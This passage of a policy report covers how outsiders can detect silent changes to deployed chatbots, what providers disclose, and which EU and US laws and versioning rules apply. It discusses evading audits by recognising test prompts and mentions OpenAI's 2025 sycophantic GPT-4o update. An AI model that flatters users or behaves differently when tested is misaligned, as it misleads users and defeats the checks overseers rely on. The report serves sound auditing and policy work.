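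In their experiments, this was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the researchers adjusted the weights once on one example conversation. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The method was much worse at detecting a lighter form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which changes the model far less at each step.

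Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months, counting only large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of these affected open-weight models. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Nebius, one of the two that declined, added that it makes changes regularly.

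They watched 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and found no changes. Even if they would have caught every large change, the true rate could be as high as one per endpoint every 2.3 years. One of the 19 was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot that later returned 129 different codes to Ristea and Mavroudis. The two studies covered different months, so they do not contradict each other, but the results are what one would expect if most of the codes belong to servers that answer almost identically. A steady mixture of slightly different servers would also look stable, because the method compares averages.

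OpenRouter gives access to many companies' models, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through it returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict access, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025, when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This made the cheapest form of the check impossible on OpenRouter.

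In a follow-up, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without log probabilities. They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At a low temperature, a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. If one token's score moves ahead by 0.05, its share of the two rises from 50% to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99% at a temperature of 0.01:

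$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{0.05/0.01} = e^5 \approx 148$$

They find border inputs by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. About 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched had at least one. They then check for a change by sending five border inputs three times each. A border input tied between two tokens gives the same token all three times a quarter of the time by chance, so one input is weak evidence of a change. All five would do so by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

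Hourly checks with this method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Over 23 days, daily checks of 53 endpoints found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice in the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. The method failed on two Amazon endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token the model produces. It would have the same difficulty with any model whose provider hides its reasoning.

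These rates come from APIs, mostly for open models, and say little about chat apps, which have more parts that can change.

### Does a detected change matter for safety?

A provider could remove a filter for questions about fasting without affecting the answer to "x". It could also replace a chip and set off an alarm even though the chatbot's advice is as safe as before. To find out whether a change matters, a tester has to measure the behaviour people are worried about.

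Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score each answer for one chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. The tester sets a tolerance, which is how far the scores may shift before it counts as a change. The test works like a series of bets that the old and new systems differ by more than the tolerance. The bettor starts with $1 and stakes the running total on each batch of answers. If the difference is within the tolerance, the bets lose money or break even on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and report a change as soon as the total reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. If each batch increased the total by 20%, reaching $20 would take 17 batches.

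The researchers fine-tuned three open models to weaken their safety training. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 answers. Detecting larger changes took fewer answers, often hundreds.

A newspaper could use this approach to monitor health advice in a chat app. Because the test scores the text that users see, it would detect a change to a filter or system prompt as well as to the model, provided the test questions triggered the difference. The newspaper would need saved answers from the earlier system and a fixed scoring method. It would also have to decide how much more dangerous the advice may become before the change counts, which is a judgement about safety rather than statistics. The test would miss changes in any behaviour it didn't score.

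### When a provider recognises the test

A provider that recognises a tester's questions can defeat all of these tests by treating those questions differently, for example by answering them with the original model while giving everyone else a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users is reliable against a determined provider.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two sets of questions. The tester publishes one set so that others can repeat the check, but keeps the other secret and changes it regularly. If the secret set detects a change and the public set doesn't, the provider may have prepared for the public test. Using both sets makes evasion harder but still doesn't prove which system is running.

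Providers have a reason not to cheat, because being caught would probably damage their reputation more than an undisclosed update would. None of the monitoring studies above reports catching a provider cheating, although successful cheating would leave little trace. A provider can also hide a change unintentionally. When Gao and colleagues ran their audit, Fireworks AI disclosed that it reused stored answers for similar requests, and a stored answer may come from a system the company has since replaced.

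### Proof with the provider's help

A provider that wants to prove what it is running can use a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that guards the software inside against tampering. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software and weights in that area and signs a report containing the hash. The server then signs each answer with a key tied to the report. This process is called *attestation*. If the provider changes anything covered by the hash, later answers come with a different report.

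Attestation covers a system prompt, filter or router only if the provider includes it in the hash. A filter on a separate server could change without affecting the attestation report. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and, as Ristea and Mavroudis note, the provider's original set-up. Even then, the hash shows only whether two answers came from the same configuration. An outsider could link an answer to a safety report only if the evaluators published the hash of the system they tested. At least one hosting company already identifies its deployments by a hash of their contents.

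Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a model with 8 billion parameters running on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected area reduced total output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, the reduction was 15%. The slowdown might be different for a large commercial model that runs on many chips, and a provider would also need a system for managing the signing keys.

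A *zero-knowledge proof* doesn't require trust in the chip. The provider publishes a mathematical commitment to its weights, then proves, without revealing them, that they produced a given answer. Anyone can check the proof, but it covers only the computation the provider has committed to, so a separate filter could still change unnoticed.

These proofs have been far too slow for a chatbot. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. A model takes one step for each token, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would need

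$$803 \times 2{,}000 = 1{,}606{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or more than 18 days. Newer systems may be faster, but an ordinary server can write such an answer in well under a minute.

Karvonen and colleagues propose a check with less overhead for people who have a trusted copy of the weights. The provider and the checker use the same seed, so both make the same random draws. The checker runs the provider's answer through the trusted copy to see whether it would have produced the same tokens. More than 98% normally match, and the mismatches are usually near-ties in which differences in hardware or rounding changed the result. With 300 tokens of output, the method could distinguish a heavily quantized model from the original almost perfectly. It adds no overhead for the provider, but for a closed model the checker would need access to the weights. A regulator or contracted auditor might get that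 access, but a journalist almost certainly would not.

| Method | Works in a chat app? | Detects changes to filters and prompts? | Shows that a change matters for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name or snapshot | The app shows a name but no snapshot | No | No |
| system_fingerprint | No | Unknown | No |
| Asking the model | Yes | Sometimes, if the prompt affects its answer | No |
| Comparing whole texts | Yes, but slowly | Only if they affect the test answers | No |
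| Monitoring 800 short answers | Impractical | Untested | No |
| Log probabilities | No | Prompts probably; filters only if "x" triggers them | No |
| Border inputs | No, because users can't set the temperature | Prompts probably; filters rarely | No |
| Scoring one behaviour | Yes, with enough answers | Only if they affect the scored answers | Yes, for that behaviour |
| Replay with trusted weights | Only with the provider's records | Prompts, if the checker has the original; filters no | No |
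| Attestation | Only if the provider builds it in | Only those that the hash covers | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Too slow so far | Only those that the proof covers | No |

Most of these methods also can't identify the system behind a past conversation unless someone collected answers from that system at the time. If the woman in Berlin had received a signed report with her fasting plan and saved both, a checker in Boston who got a safe answer with a different report would know that the two configurations differed, but not whether the difference had anything to do with fasting. Without a signature, an auditor could still replay her conversation if the provider had kept the old weights, the seed and the model's full input, including the system prompt and any memories. A close match would be strong evidence that those weights produced the plan.

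## What must providers disclose, and what do they disclose?

Outsiders who want to match a chatbot's answer to a safety report depend mostly on what the provider publishes. With each major model, large providers usually release a *system card* or *model card*, which describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than two hundred pages. But a parent who reads that a model handles questions about eating disorders safely also needs to know whether their child is using that model. That requires a *chain of custody*, a checkable link from the version named in a safety evaluation to the version that answers users.

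### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall looked for such a link at nine providers that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions in their Silent Updates Scorecard cover topics such as model names, changelogs, notice before a model is retired, and whether safety evaluations name the exact version tested. One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a passage to support each score. A co-author checked whether the passages justified the scores but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed.

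The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere and AI21 could get only 35 points because they have no comparable chat app. Adjusting for that raises the average to 45.0% and puts Cohere narrowly ahead of OpenAI in percentage terms. The totals are a poor guide to whether outsiders can identify a system, and the answers to individual questions are more useful. A provider gets one point for naming the exact version in its safety evaluation, the same as for a changelog that software can read, but can get three for a long notice period before retirement.

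| What the provider offers | Number of providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Notes on changes that affect safety, such as new filters | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
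| A way to match an API answer to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot now running in the chat app | 0 of 7 |

Providers document launches and prices more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves. Fewer than half of the nine providers describe such changes, though the paper is inconsistent about the exact number, giving four in words and three in the score beside them.

Where every provider scored zero, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples in the documentation, archived pages and system card appendices, so they are unlikely to have missed a prominent disclosure. But a zero shows only that a provider does not publish the information. OpenAI, for example, presumably knows which snapshot ChatGPT is running, even though users don't.

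The Scorecard also leaves out some useful disclosures. None of the 29 questions is about system prompts, so Anthropic gets no credit for publishing the ones its chat apps use, which can show a checker that the instructions changed between two dates. Only Mistral earned the point for including its chatbot's updates in the changelog for developers. OpenAI describes changes to ChatGPT in separate release notes, which are incomplete but still useful.

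No provider ties its content policy to particular model versions, which Abraham and Bucknall count as a gap. It seems less serious than the other gaps, because if a provider dates its policies and keeps the old ones available, a checker can work out which rules applied on the day of a reported failure. Finding out which filter was enforcing those rules is much harder.

### From GPT-5's safety scores to the API

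GPT-5 shows how independent replication can fail even when a provider publishes a lot. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm the safety scores in OpenAI's forty-page system card. For each category of harmful request, the card reports how often answers from models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main were not unsafe.

The auditor can't simply test those two models, because the names refer to model families that OpenAI may update. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not state which snapshot produced the scores. That date is GPT-5's launch date, so the auditor could reasonably guess that the snapshot is close to what OpenAI tested. But if the auditor measured a worse score, OpenAI could reply that the card described a different version, and the auditor could not check.

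Testing ChatGPT would be even harder for the auditor, because the app doesn't show which model snapshot it is using. OpenAI's terms of use might also limit some kinds of testing, since they restrict the use of its services to build competing products.

Anthropic comes closest to naming the model it tested. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its full model names has belonged to one fixed snapshot, and the Opus 4.7 card states that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released version. For some dangerous abilities, however, the card gives the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst the model could do, but outsiders cannot reproduce such a score with the version on sale. For the other scores, outsiders know which model name to request but have to trust that the system Anthropic serves under that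 name is the one it tested.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, the ICML paper, similarly found that none of 13 providers, seven of which develop models and six of which host them, met its full disclosure standard. The standard required a provider to name the exact version it had evaluated, show a version identifier in its API, and explain which changes in behaviour would lead it to repeat its safety tests or narrow its earlier claims.

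The last requirement matters a great deal for silent updates. Six of the nine providers in the Scorecard repeat their safety evaluations for major releases, but readers also need to know whether a new system prompt or a looser filter would trigger a new test. The two reviews probably cover many of the same companies, so their agreement is evidence that the finding does not depend on one team's scoring, but weaker evidence that it holds across the industry.

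### The same model from another company

Many businesses get their models from a *host*, a company that runs models developed by others. Abraham and Bucknall assessed seven hosts against four criteria. Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each met three, and Fireworks AI met two.

A host can alter a model's responses without changing its weights. Microsoft's service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have. A dangerous request might therefore get an answer from OpenAI and a refusal from Microsoft, even though both services use the same name for the model.

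Hosts can also run the same weights at different numerical precision. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the precision for each model. Someone who compares gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on Together AI and Groq therefore knows the precision only for Together AI. If the answers differ, the tester can't rule out quantization as a cause.

Hosts such as Amazon can help people check an old report because they may keep offering a model after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Amazon also kept Cohere's command-r-03-2024 available for about eleven months after Cohere retired it. A result from Amazon would be good evidence about the weights, but weaker evidence about the original service, which may have had different filters.

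Replicate identifies model versions most reliably. It labels each version with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a researcher who records the hash can later confirm that a version is identical to the one originally tested. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed, identifiable versions are practical. That seems right for a single packaged model. A chatbot whose filters, memory and search results change separately would be harder to preserve this way, though its provider could still publish a hash of each part it controls.

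### Contracts that restrict testing

If providers do not show which version they serve, outsiders have to test the service themselves, and contracts can restrict that testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have clauses that could be used against it. Cohere's terms ban use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services for competing products. Among the hosts, Together AI bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking", although it discloses more about precision than any other host in the sample.

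Abraham and Bucknall count both kinds of clause as barriers because a provider could plausibly apply either one to an independent test. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A provider can stop a test without winning in court, by closing the tester's account. If it does so in the middle of a month of daily measurements, the tester cannot recover the missing days afterwards.

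The figure of six still needs to be read with caution, because only one of the nine providers explicitly bans benchmarking. OpenAI was one of Anthropic's main competitors, so that case shows little about how Anthropic would treat a newspaper checking a fasting plan. Some providers have helped outside researchers. OpenAI and Google, for example, gave credits for the daily election questions of 2024.

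However, it is not always clear who counts as a competitor. Another host could have called the 2024 audit of Llama endpoints a competitor's benchmark because Liang is connected with Together AI. University laboratories that train their own models could face the same objection.

Only Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 have no such restrictions. Meta and AI21 also have the two lowest totals on the Scorecard, while Cohere has the highest percentage and the most explicit ban. A provider that publishes a lot does not necessarily allow much checking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing in the public interest and clearer rules on which changes providers must disclose.

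### The EU's AI Act

The laws now in force deal mainly with models and the risks they pose, and much less with the settings that determine which answer a user gets. The EU's AI Act requires providers of *general-purpose models*, which can do many tasks, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. They must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request, and some information to businesses that build products on the model. The public is entitled to much less, chiefly a summary of the training material.

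Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet these duties. Under the code, a provider gives the AI Office a safety report on each such model and updates the report if later events materially undermine its conclusions. If the model is among the provider's own most capable, the provider must normally update the report at least every six months.

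OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, so a report issued every six months could have fallen two or three updates behind, unless one of them had been serious enough to require a new report sooner. A short A/B test could begin and end between two reports.

The rules are also unclear about how large a change must be before they apply. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the rules use words such as "material" and "substantial" without defining them by how the system behaves. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for when a modification is substantial, but it is based on computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt requires no training, so a provider could make a cautious chatbot reckless with a single sentence without getting any closer to the threshold.

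Besides applying the threshold, a provider that has signed the code must consider whether the change undermines its safety report. But that report concerns systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a prompt that made a chatbot give careless advice about fasting could harm many users without affecting any of the report's conclusions.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act gives regulators and researchers better access. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT had joined this group as a "very large online search engine". According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a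 "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine partly because it can search the web to answer users.

OpenAI has four months from the designation to comply with the DSA's stricter duties, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives the deadline as January 2027, so these duties had not yet begun at the start of December 2026. The Commission had already applied the DSA to a chatbot by opening proceedings over Grok.

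*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the new duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function. By OpenAI's count, 159.1 million people use that function, but they are only some of ChatGPT's users. It is unclear whether the duties would cover a fasting plan that ChatGPT wrote without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

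For the parts it covers, the law regulates the deployed system more closely than the AI Act does. OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must consider regional and linguistic differences, so it should identify problems like Copilot's uneven election filter of 2024. An independent auditor will check OpenAI's compliance, and the company will have to publish versions of the assessment and the audit.

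The Commission can also require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. It could therefore ask OpenAI which versions of ChatGPT the company was comparing in Germany in a particular week, and what it measured.

Researchers have a separate right of access under Article 40 of the law. They must apply to a regulator and show that they belong to a research organisation and that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU. A university team might ask for a dated list of the ChatGPT configurations German users received, with the share of users who received each one. The list would show whether a failed replication had tested the same system. OpenAI could object that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and the regulator would have to decide. Nobody has yet been able to make such a request for ChatGPT, so the value of this right for checking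 chatbot failures is unproven.

This procedure would be of little use to a journalist on a deadline, because an application takes time and most journalists do not belong to a research organisation. The data could still settle a dispute months later if OpenAI had kept it.

### New and "substantially modified" models in California

Three US states have passed laws on *frontier models*, which they define as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

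The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of *catastrophic risk* and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

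The law does not require the report to identify a snapshot, so a developer could comply fully and still leave an auditor with the same problem that GPT-5's system card does.

The law does not define "substantially modified." Large developers must instead publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial. Two developers could therefore make the same change, and only one might have to report it. An advantage of this approach is that a developer knows better than a legislature which changes affect its models. Developers must also comply with their own frameworks, so outsiders can compare what a developer did with the criteria it published, though only for changes they have heard about.

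The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, and it sets no minimum number of users. Giving a new model to 1% of accounts in an A/B test would therefore seem to require a report, just as a full release would. However, the law excludes access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer could argue that this exclusion covers A/B tests, because their purpose is to compare two versions.

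The exclusion is more naturally read as applying to invited testers. Someone who asks a chatbot about fasting wants an answer and may not know that a test is under way. But the text is unclear about whose purpose counts, so a developer could argue that it need not report a short test.

Changes outside the model are even less likely to need a report. The law counts fine-tuning and other "material modifications" towards a model's training, which suggests that it was meant to cover changes to the weights. Adding a router that chooses between two existing models would not modify either of them, and neither would changing a system prompt.

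Filters are a harder case. Anthropic's adjustment of the biology filter for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 did not change the model, but that filter protects against one of the catastrophic risks in the law. A developer that removes such a filter after describing it as a safeguard in its framework may be violating that framework. The developer is also barred from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Neither rule would apply to a filter unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as one for questions about dieting.

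OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 came before the law, but it can still be used to test the law's requirements. OpenAI expected the effect on GPT-4o's behaviour to be subtle, so it might well have judged that the modification was not substantial. If it had published a report anyway, it would have had to give the model's release date and supported languages, but not to mention flattery or its testers' doubts.

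The rules on incidents would not have helped either. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the term covers events such as injuries after a loss of control over a model, not dangerous health advice to one person. The state's public records law also gives the public no right to see the individual reports.

### New York's version

New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same trigger and the same list of transparency report contents as California's law, so it has the same gaps.

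One difference is that a large developer must describe its safety practices "in detail", which might lead to clearer criteria for a substantial modification. It also has 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Every two years, it must renew a statement filed with a new state office, which covers its owners, addresses and contacts but not its model versions.

The law allows the new office to address these gaps by considering further reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. It might, for example, require large developers to name the evaluated snapshot in each transparency report. Its power to demand a public log of system prompts is less certain, because its rules must fit the purpose of a law about frontier models and catastrophic risk.

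New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which is small for companies of this size. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). That would be $30 million for a company with revenue of $500 million, the bottom of New York's range for large developers.

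### Illinois brings in auditors

Illinois goes further than the other two states and is the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin a year later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a large developer has met the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including documents the developer published in redacted form. The developer pays for the audit, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.

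An auditor may therefore learn about changes that never reach the public. To check whether a developer reported every substantial modification, the auditor would need to know about the unreported ones. A careful auditor would ask for a complete list of releases, including versions that reached only a test group, and compare each with the developer's own criteria. A less careful one might read the framework, interview a few managers and look only at announced changes. The law requires audits to follow generally accepted standards but does not specify which records an auditor has to examine.

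The section on audits also does not require developers to keep a history of their configurations. A developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is in service and for five years afterwards, but if it deletes the record of a three-day A/B test before the auditor arrives, the report will not contain that record.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. It may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but must explain what kind of information it removed and why. The removed material could easily include the description of an A/B test.

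Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. The summaries would be more useful for that purpose if the law also required a snapshot name, because without one, people trying to verify the results might not know which version to test.

### What each law would reveal

| Law | A/B test | New system prompt or filter | Routing rule | Regional difference | Who would learn of it |
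|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | If it materially affects the safety report | If it materially affects the safety report | If it materially affects the safety report | Unlikely | Mainly the AI Office |
| Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT's search | If the Commission asks | If the Commission asks | If the Commission asks | Probably, if it creates a serious risk | The Commission and auditors; possibly approved researchers; the public in part |
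| California and New York | Perhaps, if an arm has a new or substantially modified model | Probably not | Probably not | No, apart from supported languages | The public |
| Illinois | As in California, or if the auditor asks | Only if the auditor asks | Only if the auditor asks | Only if the auditor asks | The auditor; the public in part |

Documents produced under the three American laws are public, but they need not mention most of the changes that spoil a replication. European regulators can ask about nearly all of these changes, but they do not have to share the answers with the person whose report is in doubt.

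Regulators could therefore learn more about the Berlin woman's case from some chatbot providers than from others. If ChatGPT had searched the web for her fasting plan in February 2027, the Commission could ask OpenAI which configuration had answered her and how many other people had it. If the plan had come from Claude, which was not among the services the Commission designated in August 2026, the AI Office could ask Anthropic for its documentation of the model, but that might not include the filter or system prompt running that evening. In either case, these laws would give her no right to a public answer, and a checker in Boston would still have to guess which configuration had produced the plan.

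## Which versioning and disclosure rules would help?

Regulators could require providers to disclose more of what they know about the configuration behind an answer such as the Berlin woman's fasting plan. The least demanding rule would have providers put a short code on every answer, and the most demanding would have them investigate complaints in their own logs.

### A code on every answer

If every answer carried a code for the configuration that produced it, in the chat app as well as the API, two people with different codes would know that they had reached different configurations. In the earlier calculation, a checker who is 70% confident in a report and fails to replicate it on the same configuration should become about 20% confident. If the codes differ and the checker's configuration never had the fault, the attempt is equally likely to fail whether the report is true or false, so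 the checker's confidence should stay at 70%. The code would therefore help providers rebut false reports and help users defend true ones.

Two requests to the same dated OpenAI snapshot usually returned different system_fingerprint codes. A more useful code would identify each part separately, for example M5 for the model, P31 for the system prompt, F12 for the filter and R4 for the router. A checker who saw that only the filter differed could then ask whether that filter was related to fasting.

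Programmers have long used names that identify one exact version. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of Git, a program that stores every version of a set of files. A *branch* name moves to the newest version, as an alias does. A *tag* marks one version, but someone can move it, so it resembles a model snapshot, which stays fixed only while the provider keeps its promise not to change it. A *commit hash* always identifies the same version, because Git calculates it from the contents.

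Replicate's content hashes do the same for models. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, developers publish a new version whenever they retrain a model, fix a bug or update software the model depends on.

A chatbot is harder to label because some of what the model reads differs from person to person. If the hash covered memories and search results, nearly every answer would have a different hash, so the provider would have to leave them out and show only whether memory and search were on. A hash also doesn't show how much has changed, since correcting a comma in the system prompt alters it as completely as deleting a safety rule.

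Hashes can protect trade secrets, because nobody can work out a model's weights from a hash of them. Hashing is less safe for settings with few possible values. If a router sends a whole-number percentage of requests to a cheaper model, a competitor could hash all 101 possible percentages and see which one matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the setting before hashing it.

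Attackers might also open new accounts and check each filter's version code until they found an old one. They can already look for a weak filter by sending it forbidden requests, so the code would mainly save them time. That time could matter in the hours after a serious hole becomes known, so a provider could reasonably hide the version code until it had protected every account, then add the code to the saved conversations.

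Outsiders would still have to trust the provider to print the right code, unless it also used attestation.

### A dated log of changes

The provider would publish a log of what the codes mean. Each new system prompt, filter or routing rule would be listed with its code, a short description, the dates, the countries and the share of accounts that received it. A checker could then see whether anything relevant had changed between two tests. If a change reached 5% of accounts, the log alone would not show whether a particular person had it, so the log works best together with codes on answers. The log also would not show whether a change affected the advice.

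A rule requiring providers to log changes need not delay safety fixes, because a provider could release a fix first and log it within, say, a week. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce flattery, it could have logged the change on Monday.

A provider that makes ten changes a day would add 3,650 entries to the log each year. But a checker comparing answers from Tuesday and Friday would need to consider only about 30 of them, and could search by country or by code to find the few that applied.

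Changelog entries need not help attackers much. A checker who reads "Tightened the filter for questions about extreme dieting" learns what to look for but not the filter's rules. For changes related to biological weapons, the provider could give the details to a regulator and publish only the date and the words "safety filter", so the public would still know that something had changed.

A small company that keeps its software in Git already has the dates and contents of most changes, so it should be able to afford codes and a basic log. Archives and investigations cost more, so lawmakers could limit those duties to large companies, as the American state laws do with some of their requirements.

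### Revealing the arm of an experiment

A provider could tell users immediately which arm of an A/B test they are in, or wait until the test ends. Immediate disclosure would be more useful to people checking a reported failure but, as McKinley warned, could distort the test's results.

A compromise is to show users a meaningless code, such as P31b, immediately and explain it later. Some users would compare their experiences and guess which version they had, but most would have little to react to. The provider could publish the content and size of each test arm within 30 days of the test ending. This rule would need a final deadline for holdout groups, which can last for months, and an exception for safety complaints. The delay would also protect most trade secrets, since competitors would learn about a planned feature only after the test.

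The rule should cover only experiments that can affect answers, partly to protect users' privacy. A user in 30 experiments, each split evenly between two arms, has one of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations. That is roughly the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, so a screenshot showing all 30 codes could identify the account. Disclosing only five experiments would reduce the number of possible combinations to 32.

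Knowing which arm of a rollout produced a fault isn't enough to tell whether the change being tested caused it. The provider can investigate that better than anyone, because it assigned accounts to the arms at random. If dangerous fasting plans were much more common in one arm than in the other, the change was probably responsible. The provider could publish the number of such plans in each arm along with its description of the arms.

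### Which changes need new tests?

Logging a change takes much less work than repeating a safety evaluation, so a rule has to specify which changes need only a log entry and which need new tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own obligation.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores or refusals shift past a threshold, or a dangerous new ability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation; regulators might also reconsider the system's legal classification |
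| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift past a threshold | Update the system's documentation |
| Component | Any change to system prompts, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or the software that splits text into tokens | Log the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger would help most with failed replications. It would have covered OpenAI's cut to the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January 2026. But OpenAI shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and a company can't log a mistake until it notices. The same goes for Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025. A drift test might catch such faults sooner, although Anthropic's own tests missed them. The proposal also doesn't specify whether a change counts if it reaches only 1% of accounts in an A/B test, but it should count for the purpose of checking reports.

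Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and give no numbers. They expect regulators and providers to negotiate which behaviours matter and how large a shift should count.

Setting a threshold is partly a statistical problem. Chishti and colleagues propose that companies that build on a model test each update before adopting it, for example by requiring a pass rate above 95% on database tasks. If a company runs 100 independent tasks, an update needs at least 96 passes. An update with a true pass rate of 97% would fail by chance about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 93% would get through about 16% of the time. More tasks would reduce both errors but cost more. Chat app users can't protect themselves this way, because they can't stay on the old version while they test the new one.

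An average score can also hide a serious change in one subject. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 prompts, ten of them about eating disorders. If an update turns all ten answers from safe to dangerous, the overall score changes by one percentage point, which is below a two-point threshold. Separate thresholds for each subject and language would catch the change, but they would need more prompts and produce more false alarms.

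A provider that knows the threshold can also stay just below it. If the provider compared each version only with the previous one, five updates that each reduced refusals by 1.5 points would never cross a two-point threshold, despite a total drop of 7.5 points. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one would prevent this. Providers might also train their models on the known test prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest secret or regularly changed prompts, as Ristea and Mavroudis do, but accept that these would only reduce the problem.

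They also expect providers to object to the cost, to more exposure to audits, and to losing some freedom to change systems quietly. The rule is largely meant to limit that freedom. Cost is a better objection, and it applies more to the capability trigger than to logging.

### Change plans for medical devices

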